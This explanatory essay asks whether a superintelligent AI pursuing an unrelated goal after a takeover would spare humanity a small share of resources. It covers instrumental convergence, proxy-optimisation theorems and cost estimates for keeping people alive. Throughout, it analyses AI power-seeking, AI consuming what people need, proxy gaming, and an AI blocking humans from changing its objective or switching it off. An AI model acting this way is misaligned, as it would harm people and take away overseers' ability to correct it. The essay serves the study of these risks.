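# Whether a resource-hungry AI would leave humans room to live well

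## The question and the ideas it rests on

One question in the study of advanced artificial intelligence is what would happen to people if an AI far more capable than humanity held effectively all power and pursued a goal unrelated to them. Such an AI might have a use for every resource within its reach, including the matter and energy people need to live. People need only a small fraction of what it could use. Would it leave them that much, and would that be enough for a good life?

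In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated Earth's share of the Sun's light in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that share of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. Human bodies need far less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Each runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That figure covers only metabolism, so it measures what people need for bare survival rather than for a good life.

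The question assumes that the AI is powerful. Whether any AI will ever have such power is a separate question, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can still ask what would follow if one did.

### Objectives and maximisers

An agent, in this literature, is a system that has goals and beliefs and acts on them. Its objective, or utility function, is the rule by which it ranks outcomes, written as a number to be made larger. Since an agent seldom knows exactly what an act will lead to, it also needs a way to compare uncertain prospects. Expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), supplies one. For each act *a*, multiply the utility *u* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up the products:

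EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

A maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective.

Suppose an AI runs a factory and aims to maximise the expected number of paperclips it makes. Plan A yields 100 paperclips for certain. Plan B yields 300 with probability one half and none otherwise, and it drains a nearby town's water supply. Plan A has an expected value of 100, and Plan B has an expected value of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, so the AI picks Plan B. The loss of the town's water could affect this choice only by affecting the number of paperclips.

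Under a different objective, an outcome is worth 1 if the factory makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 if it makes fewer. Plan A then scores 1 and Plan B scores 0.5, so the same maximiser picks Plan A. The term "maximiser" therefore describes how an agent chooses and leaves open what its objective rewards. Tarsney (2025) makes the same distinction formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, noting that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. It is still a substantial assumption that AI systems maximise expected utility. A common defence is that agents who violate the theory expose themselves to sure losses, so training would weed them out, but Tarsney is sceptical of this.

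### Any goal, and the means to it

The definition of a maximiser does not tie its skill to the content of its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is an end that the agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could be very good at all of this while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

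Some philosophers hold that a fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and feel moved by them. Bostrom's thesis can accommodate that view because it defines intelligence narrowly, so an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. Bostrom also allows small exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers which agents are possible and doesn't estimate which ones people are likely to build.

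An AI could end up with a goal unrelated to human welfare without anyone choosing it. Designers often reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they care about, and the system may then pursue this proxy objective instead of their fuller goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head.

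Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The 2012 paper discusses five: the agent's own survival, the preservation of its present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. The last bears on whether an AI would leave a small share for humans. Machines with goals as different as calculating digits of pi and making paperclips would both have a use for more matter and energy, the first for computers and the second for metal.

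In Bostrom's account, technology strengthens the point because a mature technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything, such as faster computation, backup systems or defences. It would also make distant resources easy to obtain. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds, launching one successful probe would be enough to open up a large part of the universe. Bostrom qualified this by noting that an agent without such technology may use up more resources than it gains by trying to acquire more, and that an agent that starts late may find its rivals have already taken everything.

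The paperclip maximiser, which goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), combines the two theses. It is an extremely capable AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity as a side effect of consuming the resources people need to live. According to the entry *paperclip maximizer* on the discussion forum LessWrong, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional weight.

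Writers use the phrase "instrumental convergence" for claims of quite different strength. One is that power and resources would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger claim is that most agents would actually pursue them, which is less certain because an agent may have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some for others. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's aims, but that this does not mean the person would rob a bank. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

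Tarsney argues that convergence often cannot predict which option an agent will take without some knowledge of its final goals, because an observer cannot tell which option offers more power. Prediction becomes easier when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### Takeover as a separate question

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that egregiously violate their developers' intentions. The definition excludes power that AIs gain by trading with people and largely honouring the deals. All the paper's estimates of deaths are conditional on a takeover having happened.

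Whether an AI would seize power depends on conditions that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts into three groups in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). The AI has to make coherent plans and consider seizing power among them. It has to care about outcomes far enough ahead that it would have time to gain the power and use it. And seizing power has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who has an even chance of stealing about $10 million if she tries to hack her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how content she is with her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads failure.

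Two of those considerations matter much less for an AI that could take over very easily and by many routes. It has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever acts it is averse to. It then mainly has to compare having the world with not having it. Whether it leaves humans a sliver is a later question, which arises once the AI has the world and its objective determines what happens to the Sun, the Earth and the people on it.

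### Four outcomes that debates run together

People who disagree about what would follow a takeover often have different futures in mind. Three yes-or-no questions can distinguish the main ones.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they run their own lives? | Do they control humanity's future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Survival in confinement | Yes | No | No |
| Comfortable life without power | Yes | Yes | No |
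| Flourishing with control of one's own future | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Redwood Research defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. Its definition of death includes some cases in which a body or mind survives. If an AI scanned someone's brain and ran it as a computer program, that person would count as dead unless they would have accepted the procedure on reflection. A person would also count as dead if the AI rewired them, without their informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences.

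Confinement could take many forms. An AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives stranger examples. An AI might keep people apart so that they could not kill each other. It might steer how humanity changes until people suited its odd preferences. It might digitise everyone and leave them in a simulated world, where the first to master the environment would become dictators until the stars went out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

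*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes a comfortable life without power from other outcomes. Humanity would keep a small allotment of resources, and only the size of that allotment would limit how well people lived. By the essay's figures, they would lose almost all of about four billion reachable galaxies. Nobody could grow into a mind on the scale of the ruling AIs, and in the very distant future, as resources everywhere ran low, human lives and civilisations would have to shrink or end sooner. In flourishing with control, by contrast, people would hold a real share of those resources and decide for themselves what humanity became.

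Room to live well means enough resources, safety and freedom for people to lead good lives. Extinction rules it out, and so does confinement of the kinds just described. People could have room to live well in comfort but without power, even if they had permanently lost control of the future. The boundary between confinement and comfort is blurred, though. A single solar system would be ample for everyone now alive, but descendants who knew what lay outside it might feel confined.

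How much the distinctions matter depends on what a person values. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI with no concern for humanity would destroy it. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed how likely that was, and said he also cared a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, apart from whether people literally die. Soares replied that it made little difference whether humanity ended up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere at all, compared with losing the resources of the universe. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. The usual vocabulary hides this disagreement. Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" includes permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies, but many people would not call that "doom", as a commenter notes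 in the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*.

### Three possible protections

Once an AI holds all the power, people can no longer enforce anything against it, so whatever protects them has to work through the AI's objective or the way it chooses. Three kinds of protection might work this way, and the factory example can show how each would.

The AI might spare people out of self-interest or out of concern for them. Self-interest would be enough if the townspeople also staffed the factory and losing them would reduce expected output by more than 50 paperclips. Plan B would then fall below Plan A, and the town would keep its water. Indifference, unlike hostility, means giving human welfare no weight for or against. Slight concern means giving it a positive weight that is very small beside other goals. For concern alone to save the town's water, the AI would have to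 value that water at more than 50 paperclips, a third of Plan B's expected output. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, which is why so much of the debate concerns very small weights.

Alternatively, further resources might stop helping the AI achieve its goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares the human wants for oxygen and wealth. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe do not stockpile oxygen canisters. Most of them would, however, take an easy chance to become vastly richer. A goal is satiable, like the want for oxygen, if a limited amount of resources achieves it fully, or so nearly that more adds almost nothing. A goal is insatiable if more resources always bring a worthwhile gain, and an AI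 with such a goal is resource-hungry. The factory's original objective of making as many paperclips as possible is insatiable, while the revised objective of making at least 100 appears satiable.

The remaining protection leaves the goal as it is and limits what the AI may do or change in pursuing it. A side-constraint rules out certain acts no matter how much they would advance the goal. If it forbids draining a town's water, the agent must reject Plan B even if the plan would make a million paperclips. An impact penalty lowers a plan's score for changing the world relative to a baseline, such as the course events would have taken if the AI had done nothing. A penalty of 60 for the lost water would bring Plan B down to 90, below Plan A, but a plan that would make a million paperclips would still score far above Plan A after the same penalty. Some designs instead limit how hard the agent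 searches for the best option, so that it may never settle on an extreme plan.

The three may lead to different outcomes for people. For example, an AI bound only by a rule against killing could obey it and still keep everyone in a shelter.

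## Why an objective that leaves people out takes what they need

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* concludes that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity. It responds to the idea that an AI with none of these protections would be more likely to ignore people than to harm them.

The argument assumes that the AI is a maximiser with enough power to do as it likes. It then needs three premises:

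1. The AI gives human welfare no weight.
2. The resources people use have some value for the AI's goal.
3. Taking those resources costs the AI less than it gains from them.

An AI whose objective leaves people out takes the resources they need. For any plan that spares those resources, another plan scores higher, and nothing in the objective counts people's deaths against the higher-scoring plan. The AI would do this even without any hostility toward people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, shortly before his book with Yudkowsky came out in September 2025, Soares described human deaths as a side effect of AIs "using the world's resources towards their own ends".

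Soares supports the second premise with an argument about energy. An AI that enclosed the Sun would freeze the biosphere without touching it. It could also burn the biosphere for fuel. Soares roughly estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking or the launch of its probes, which would let it reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

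Christiano, commenting on the post, called the biosphere's energy a rounding error. He thought it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate. On this account, the AI has no particular use for anything people own, but keeping the planet liveable would slow it down. The second premise still holds in a changed form, because the AI gains time by not sparing people.

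The third premise compares the gain with the effort of getting it. Soares argues that the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy an AI would use to extract it, regardless of how much energy the Sun holds. An AI still struggling for power might decide that some human resources are not worth the effort of seizing, but one that already holds effectively all power faces little resistance.

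Much of the published disagreement is about the first premise. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover, accepts that everyone would die if the AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. He doubts that AIs would lack all such motivation. Christiano thought an AI might not care at all and might kill people incidentally for resources, but he rated this as less likely than several other routes to mass death. Soares read him as accepting the conditional claim, the only claim the post was meant to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another online supplement to their book, where they call an AI that consumes the Earth for resources the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI. That forecast depends on the first premise being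 true, or very nearly true, of the AIs people actually build.

### Why the size of the universe does not help

An AI with access to the whole Solar System does not have to choose between Earth and everything else. As Soares puts it, it "can just harvest both". The common reply that space is enormous, so an AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone, overlooks this.

Suppose a world contains 100 units of resource, people need 1 of them to live, and an AI's objective is the number of units it holds. The AI scores 99 if it leaves people their unit and 100 if it takes it, so an AI that maximises its score takes all 100.

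If the world had 2.2 billion units instead, people's one unit would be about the same share of the total as Earth's share of sunlight, but taking it would still raise the AI's score by exactly one. The AI would also gain from taking the unit if its objective had diminishing returns. If its score were the square root of the units it holds, for example, it would score 10 with 100 units and about 9.95 with 99.

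An AI that holds 99 of 100 units may leave the last one alone if taking it would use up too much. If taking it uses up 0.2 units, the AI ends with 99.8, so it goes ahead. If taking it uses up 1.5 units, the AI would end with 98.5, so it leaves people alone. In both cases, the AI compares what it would use up with the one unit it would gain, and the 99 it already has make no difference. A large universe helps people only if the AI already has some reason to spare them, because even a weak reason can be enough when other resources are plentiful.

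Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on Earth's sunlight compares the Sun's output to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which was about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that alone does not lead him to send it to a stranger.

Readers of the essay objected that Arnault gives a good deal to charity, and that he could not afford to give everybody $77, which would cost more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the comparison very narrowly. It does not imply that Arnault has never done any good, and Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Whether he buys the cookie depends much more on his wanting it than on his $170 billion. The comparison succeeds against the one inference it targets,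 which is that superintelligences will leave humanity alone, even if they do not care about it, because the Solar System is so large. Since there is only one Earth, sparing people would take a small part of an AI's resources, but an indifferent AI has no reason to give up even that much.

### A model of objectives that leave something out

In the 100-unit world, the objective includes only the AI's own holdings. Designers would normally try to write down what people care about, but would probably miss something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models such omissions mathematically.

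In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s_L*), one for each attribute that people care about. Its other parts are as follows:

- **True utility**, *U*(*s*), measures how good a state is for people. It is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and strictly increasing, meaning that more of any attribute always makes it higher.
- **The constraint** is that *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing. More of any attribute uses up more of a shared budget.
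- **A floor**, *b_i*, is the lowest value that attribute *i* can take.
- **The proxy**, *Ũ*, is the objective the AI receives. It depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. It is continuous and strictly increasing in those and ignores the rest.

The AI starts from some initial state and moves the world gradually through feasible states, those that respect the constraint and the floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume complete optimisation, meaning that the proxy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest value that any feasible state offers, or rises without limit if there is no highest value.

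Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles at some state *s*\*, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an unmentioned attribute *k* is above its floor at *s*\*. Lowering it by a small amount ε frees part of the budget, because *C* is strictly increasing. Because *C* is also continuous, the freed part is enough to raise some mentioned attribute *j* by some δ > 0. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than *s*\*, since the proxy does not depend on *k* and increases with *j*. But under complete optimisation, no feasible state can have a higher proxy value than *s*\*, so *k* must be at its floor.

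The 100-unit world is a case with two attributes, the AI's units *a* and people's units *h*. The constraint is *a* + *h* − 100 ≤ 0, and both floors are zero. Because the proxy is *a* alone, maximizing it gives the AI all 100 units and leaves people with none.

That case does not fit the model perfectly, because people may not value the AI's holdings at all. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Theorem 1 requires the proxy to increase with the features it mentions, but does not require people to want more of those features. The features could include paperclips, for example. The theorem therefore covers both well-meant objectives that omit something people value and goals that have nothing to do with people.

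### A case in which things improve first

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. An attribute's square increases with the attribute only when the attribute is zero or more, so the example fits the model if each attribute's minimum is zero. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

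Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses the whole budget, since 1² + 1² + 7² + 7² = 100. Suppose also that the AI raises revenue and engagement and lowers diversity and well-being, keeping the two values in each pair equal.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
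| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility climbs from 16 to 20, the highest value possible under this constraint, and then falls below 16. Anyone who checked the system during the first half of the process would have found the proxy working well.

True utility rises and then falls because each attribute's sensitivity changes with its value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "sensitivity" for the amount by which an attribute raises true utility per unit of budget. Here, an attribute with value *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so a unit of budget does seven times as much good after the AI moves it from diversity to revenue. The sensitivities are equal when all four attributes reach 5, and every further transfer lowers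 true utility.

The last step in the table resembles the choice over Earth's sunlight. Diversity and well-being each fall from 1 to 0, while revenue and engagement each rise by 0.07. The proxy therefore rises by 0.14, while true utility falls by 1.86. The trade is terrible for people, but the AI makes it because the proxy omits diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes they used as the proxy. Adding attributes to the proxy helps the total more than it helps whatever is still left out. If the designers also included diversity, the three listed attributes would end at about 5.77 each. True utility would be 17.3, higher than at the start, but community well-being would still be zero. This is possible because true utility is a sum, which treats the attributes as substitutes for one another. If the missing attribute were food,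 a sum would be the wrong measure of how people fared, since no amount of advertising revenue makes up for starvation.

### When the loss has no limit

In the content example, the floors at zero limit the damage. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have a true utility of at least *u* is compact. Here, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

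Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when unlimited harm is guaranteed, in the following sense. For any *u*, any proxy of the kind described and any attribute it doesn't mention, if the floor on that attribute is low enough, complete optimisation eventually brings true utility down to *u* or lower.

The argument that the condition leads to harm extends the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the states with true utility of at least *u*, one has the highest proxy value and the unmentioned attribute never falls below some minimum level. If the floor lies well below that minimum, the AI can start from the state in this set with the highest proxy value, lower the unmentioned attribute further and use the freed budget for something the proxy mentions. The new state has a higher proxy value than every state in the set, so an AI that fully optimises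 the proxy must end up in a state with true utility below *u*.

An example from Neth shows how lopsided the trades can become. People care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the constraint is 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20. The AI maximizes a proxy that counts only happiness. If neither value can fall below zero, the AI ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the world started with both at 3, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If beauty can instead fall to −10, where negative values might stand for ugliness, happiness rises to about 4.32 and true utility drops to about −5.7. The AI has destroyed ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. With a floor of −100 for beauty, happiness would still be about 4.32 and true utility would be close to −96.

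Neth nonetheless thinks that Theorem 2 gives a poor account of when proxies do harm. It guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough, and real-world floors may not be. If the same world had started with happiness and beauty both at 2, optimising the proxy with floors at zero would have raised true utility from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can do harm under those too. Neth squeezes the happiness-and-beauty utility into the range between 0 and 1 and shows that the AI still ends up in a corner far from the best state.

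Theorem 1 is more relevant to humanity's survival because the loss of food, water and breathable air has a limit. People cannot have less than none of these, and having none kills them. Theorem 2 would matter more for outcomes worse than death.

Theorem 1 needs a further premise, however, because it is not always bad for an attribute to be at its lowest value. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. An AI that maximises *y* drives *x* to zero, which is also best for people, because each unit of *x* given up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to them. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, based on the idea that in the best feasible states the unmentioned features are not all at their lowest values. Where that is true, complete optimisation of the proxy cannot end in a best state. The idea is hard to doubt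 when the unmentioned features are things people need to stay alive.

### What happens without the assumptions

The theorems rest on assumptions that an actual AI might not meet, including that the proxy omits something. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at different rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. They proved that when the set of feasible states is bounded, every point on this frontier is the top choice of some such proxy, including the point that people like least.

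Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. For some weightings of the two, the AI does best by serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction entirely. So including people in an objective is not enough to protect them. In the 100-unit world, an AI that valued people's unit half as much as one of its own would still take it.

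A proxy can also go wrong without any misjudged trade-off. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The AI values three of them as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so if it maximises its score it picks the collision. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, found that in some environments a proxy can fail just as badly if it slightly rewards the steps towards a goal as ends in themselves. Results like these show that disastrous proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, leave open how likely training is to produce one.

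Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy is strictly increasing. Suppose instead that the AI in the 100-unit world gains nothing from holding more than 60 units. The proof then fails at the step where the AI spends the freed budget, because raising a mentioned attribute no longer raises the proxy. Holding 60, 99 or 100 units scores the same. People may keep their unit, but the objective gives the AI no reason to leave it to them, so their survival depends on how the AI breaks ties. An upper limit on the score does not by itself create such ties. If the objective is *a*/(*a* + 1), the score never reaches 1 but still rises with every unit, from 0.9900 at 99 units to 0.9901 at 100, so the AI takes the last one.

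The constraint also matters, because it implies that the AI could use anything people have to pursue its goal. Suppose instead that the AI could not use people's one unit, so it could hold at most 99. Taking that unit would then gain the AI nothing, and the theorem would no longer imply that people end up with zero units. This supposition denies the second premise of the argument from indifference.

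Bostrom's claim about mature technology implies that few resources would be useless to such an AI, which makes that escape less likely. Owning only things the AI can't use also wouldn't protect people from the industrial by-products that worried Christiano. If keeping the Earth cool and breathable requires the AI to build more slowly, it uses up part of the AI's budget and the constraint applies again. The constraint could also work in people's favour, if removing them would shrink that budget.

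Complete optimisation is perhaps the strongest of the assumptions. An AI that stopped when all four attributes in the content example stood at 5 would leave people with the best outcome available. One that stopped after gathering the 98 most accessible units in the 100-unit world would leave them enough to live on. Theorem 1 describes where the process ends but, as Neth points out, implies nothing about how fast it gets there. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, in their model, an AI with an imperfect objective and suitably limited capabilities can produce a better outcome than having no AI.

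Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two changes that would make a proxy safer. One is to require the AI to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain for people. But the rule can be very restrictive. In the content example, it would hold diversity and well-being at 7 and leave the AI with nothing to improve, because the current levels of revenue and engagement are already the best the remaining budget allows. The rule also requires some way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

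The other change is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off. At each stage they would choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the content example, they would begin with revenue and engagement and stop the AI when all four attributes reached 5, with true utility at 20. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. After a takeover, people would no longer have that ability, and an AI still working from the original proxy would continue until it reached the outcome in the last row of the table.

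## What sparing humanity would cost an AI

An indifferent AI takes what people need, however little it gains. If an AI has even a weak reason to spare people, the size of that gain matters, because sparing them means giving it up. The gain is simplest to state as a share of everything the AI could eventually use for its goal. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The right figure depends on whether the AI would have to give up sunlight, energy or time.

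### Sunlight and energy

The Sun's light spreads out evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks as much of that light as a flat disc with Earth's radius *R*, which has an area of π*R*². Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, given Earth's radius of 6,370 kilometres and its distance of 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun. This confirms the figure of one part in 2.2 billion in Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fraction in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* from If Anyone Builds It, but the percentage they print beside it is a hundred times too large.

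In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of how far a civilisation could spread, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the sunlight Earth intercepts at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts for human metabolism is therefore four millionths of Earth's sunlight and two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, which is 15 times the metabolic figure but only three parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

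An AI that left Earth its sunlight would lose that light and also have to do some extra work. Solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does. At half Earth's distance, a collector completes an orbit in 129 days, so a simple hole in a swarm of them would line up with Earth only about once every 200 days. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a gap could follow Earth around, but notes that arranging this would take effort. The AI would also have to aim the infrared radiation from its collectors so that it did not overheat the planet.

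An AI that can leave the Solar System would sacrifice very little by leaving humans the whole Sun. Ord estimates that the region a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Giving up one of them for good would mean losing at most one part in 10²¹ of the total, far below the bottom of Christiano's range.

### Delay

Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's notes on takeover that sparing humanity would mainly slow an AI down. An AI that wants to expand quickly starts on Earth, which has factories, minerals and, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, oceans that the AI could boil off to cool its computers. To keep people alive, it would have to hold back some of that growth or move people out of its way. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates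 that the AI would give up "probably well less than one billionth" of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

Ord's work makes it possible to check that fraction. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. Measured on a scale that factors out the expansion, its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the proportion of the volume lost each year is about three times the proportion of the radius lost:

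3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord gives this as roughly one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies out of some 20 billion. A month's delay would lose about one part in 66 billion. Greenblatt's estimate of the delay is therefore more than short enough to support his fraction, since an AI would have to wait about five and a half years to lose a full billionth. It would lose a trillionth in about two days, so Christiano's range corresponds to delays from two days to five and a half years. His own guess was nearer a month than a year.

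The physics is much more certain than the estimates of delay, which are guesses about what industry an AI that nobody has built would have. Ord finds similar proportional losses for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, so the result does not depend on very fast ships. It does assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space is accelerating. Without that acceleration, waiting would not put any galaxy permanently out of reach. Delay also lets stars burn unused, but Ord argues that starlight would be a tiny part of the energy available to a civilisation that could convert a reasonable fraction of ordinary matter into energy.

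The absolute losses are enormous, since three galaxies contain at least 150 billion stars on Ord's figures. Ord nonetheless thinks that the proportion is what matters for most purposes, because a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning could lead a patient AI to wait for reasons unrelated to people. But an AI that weighs what it could build in three galaxies against the value it places on Earth may see the loss very differently.

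### What might be preserved, by price

"Sparing humanity" could mean several things. Redwood Research ranks three of them by the resources they would take. Keeping people only as uploads (scanned minds running on computers) would take the least, keeping them physically alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take the most. The table adds stored copies, which would take even less than uploads, and room to grow, which would take even more than preserving Earth. It uses Ord's rate of loss to convert each share of resources into a delay.

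| What the AI preserves | Main cost | Share of eventual resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of minds | Scanning everyone | About a trillionth or less | Two days or less |
| Running copies of minds | Scanning, plus computing power | About a trillionth | Two days |
| People in shelters | Building shelters and moving people in | Probably under one part in 66 billion | Under a month |
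| A living Earth | Keeping destructive industry off the planet | Probably under a billionth | Under five and a half years |
| A living Earth and one galaxy to grow into | The same, plus the galaxy | A further one part in 20 billion | A further four months |

Storing copies of people would take nearly as many resources as running them, because most of the effort goes into scanning people before industry kills them. An AI with whole stars at its disposal could easily spare the computing power to run 8 billion minds. But a copy that is never run has no life, so the choice matters enormously to the people copied.

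Building shelters for humans would not have to interrupt the AI's growth for long. It could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build them, pause its most destructive work while it moved people in, and then resume it.

Keeping Earth habitable would require more restraint from an AI, because nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat. If industry on Earth grew from today's 12 trillion watts through a little over seven doublings, it would release about 1% as much heat as the planet receives in sunlight. That would warm the climate roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The AI would therefore have to move its growth into space, perhaps to the Moon and Mercury, before it had built up as much industry as it would like.

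How much the AI would lose depends on how much room it leaves people to grow. Leaving them the Sun permanently would add almost nothing to the loss. Leaving them an average galaxy would set the AI back about as much as a four-month delay. The Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take nearly three billionths of the AI's potential resources, equivalent to a delay of about 15 years. A free population might also try to build a rival AI, which the AI would probably want to guard against. Shulman, in the discussion under Soares's post, argued that several AI police for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

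An AI with enough resources to keep people in shelters could usually keep Earth's biosphere alive too, because the extra resources needed are less than a billionth of what it will have. But it would need a reason to use them this way, and wanting only to prevent human extinction would not be one.

### An impatient AI

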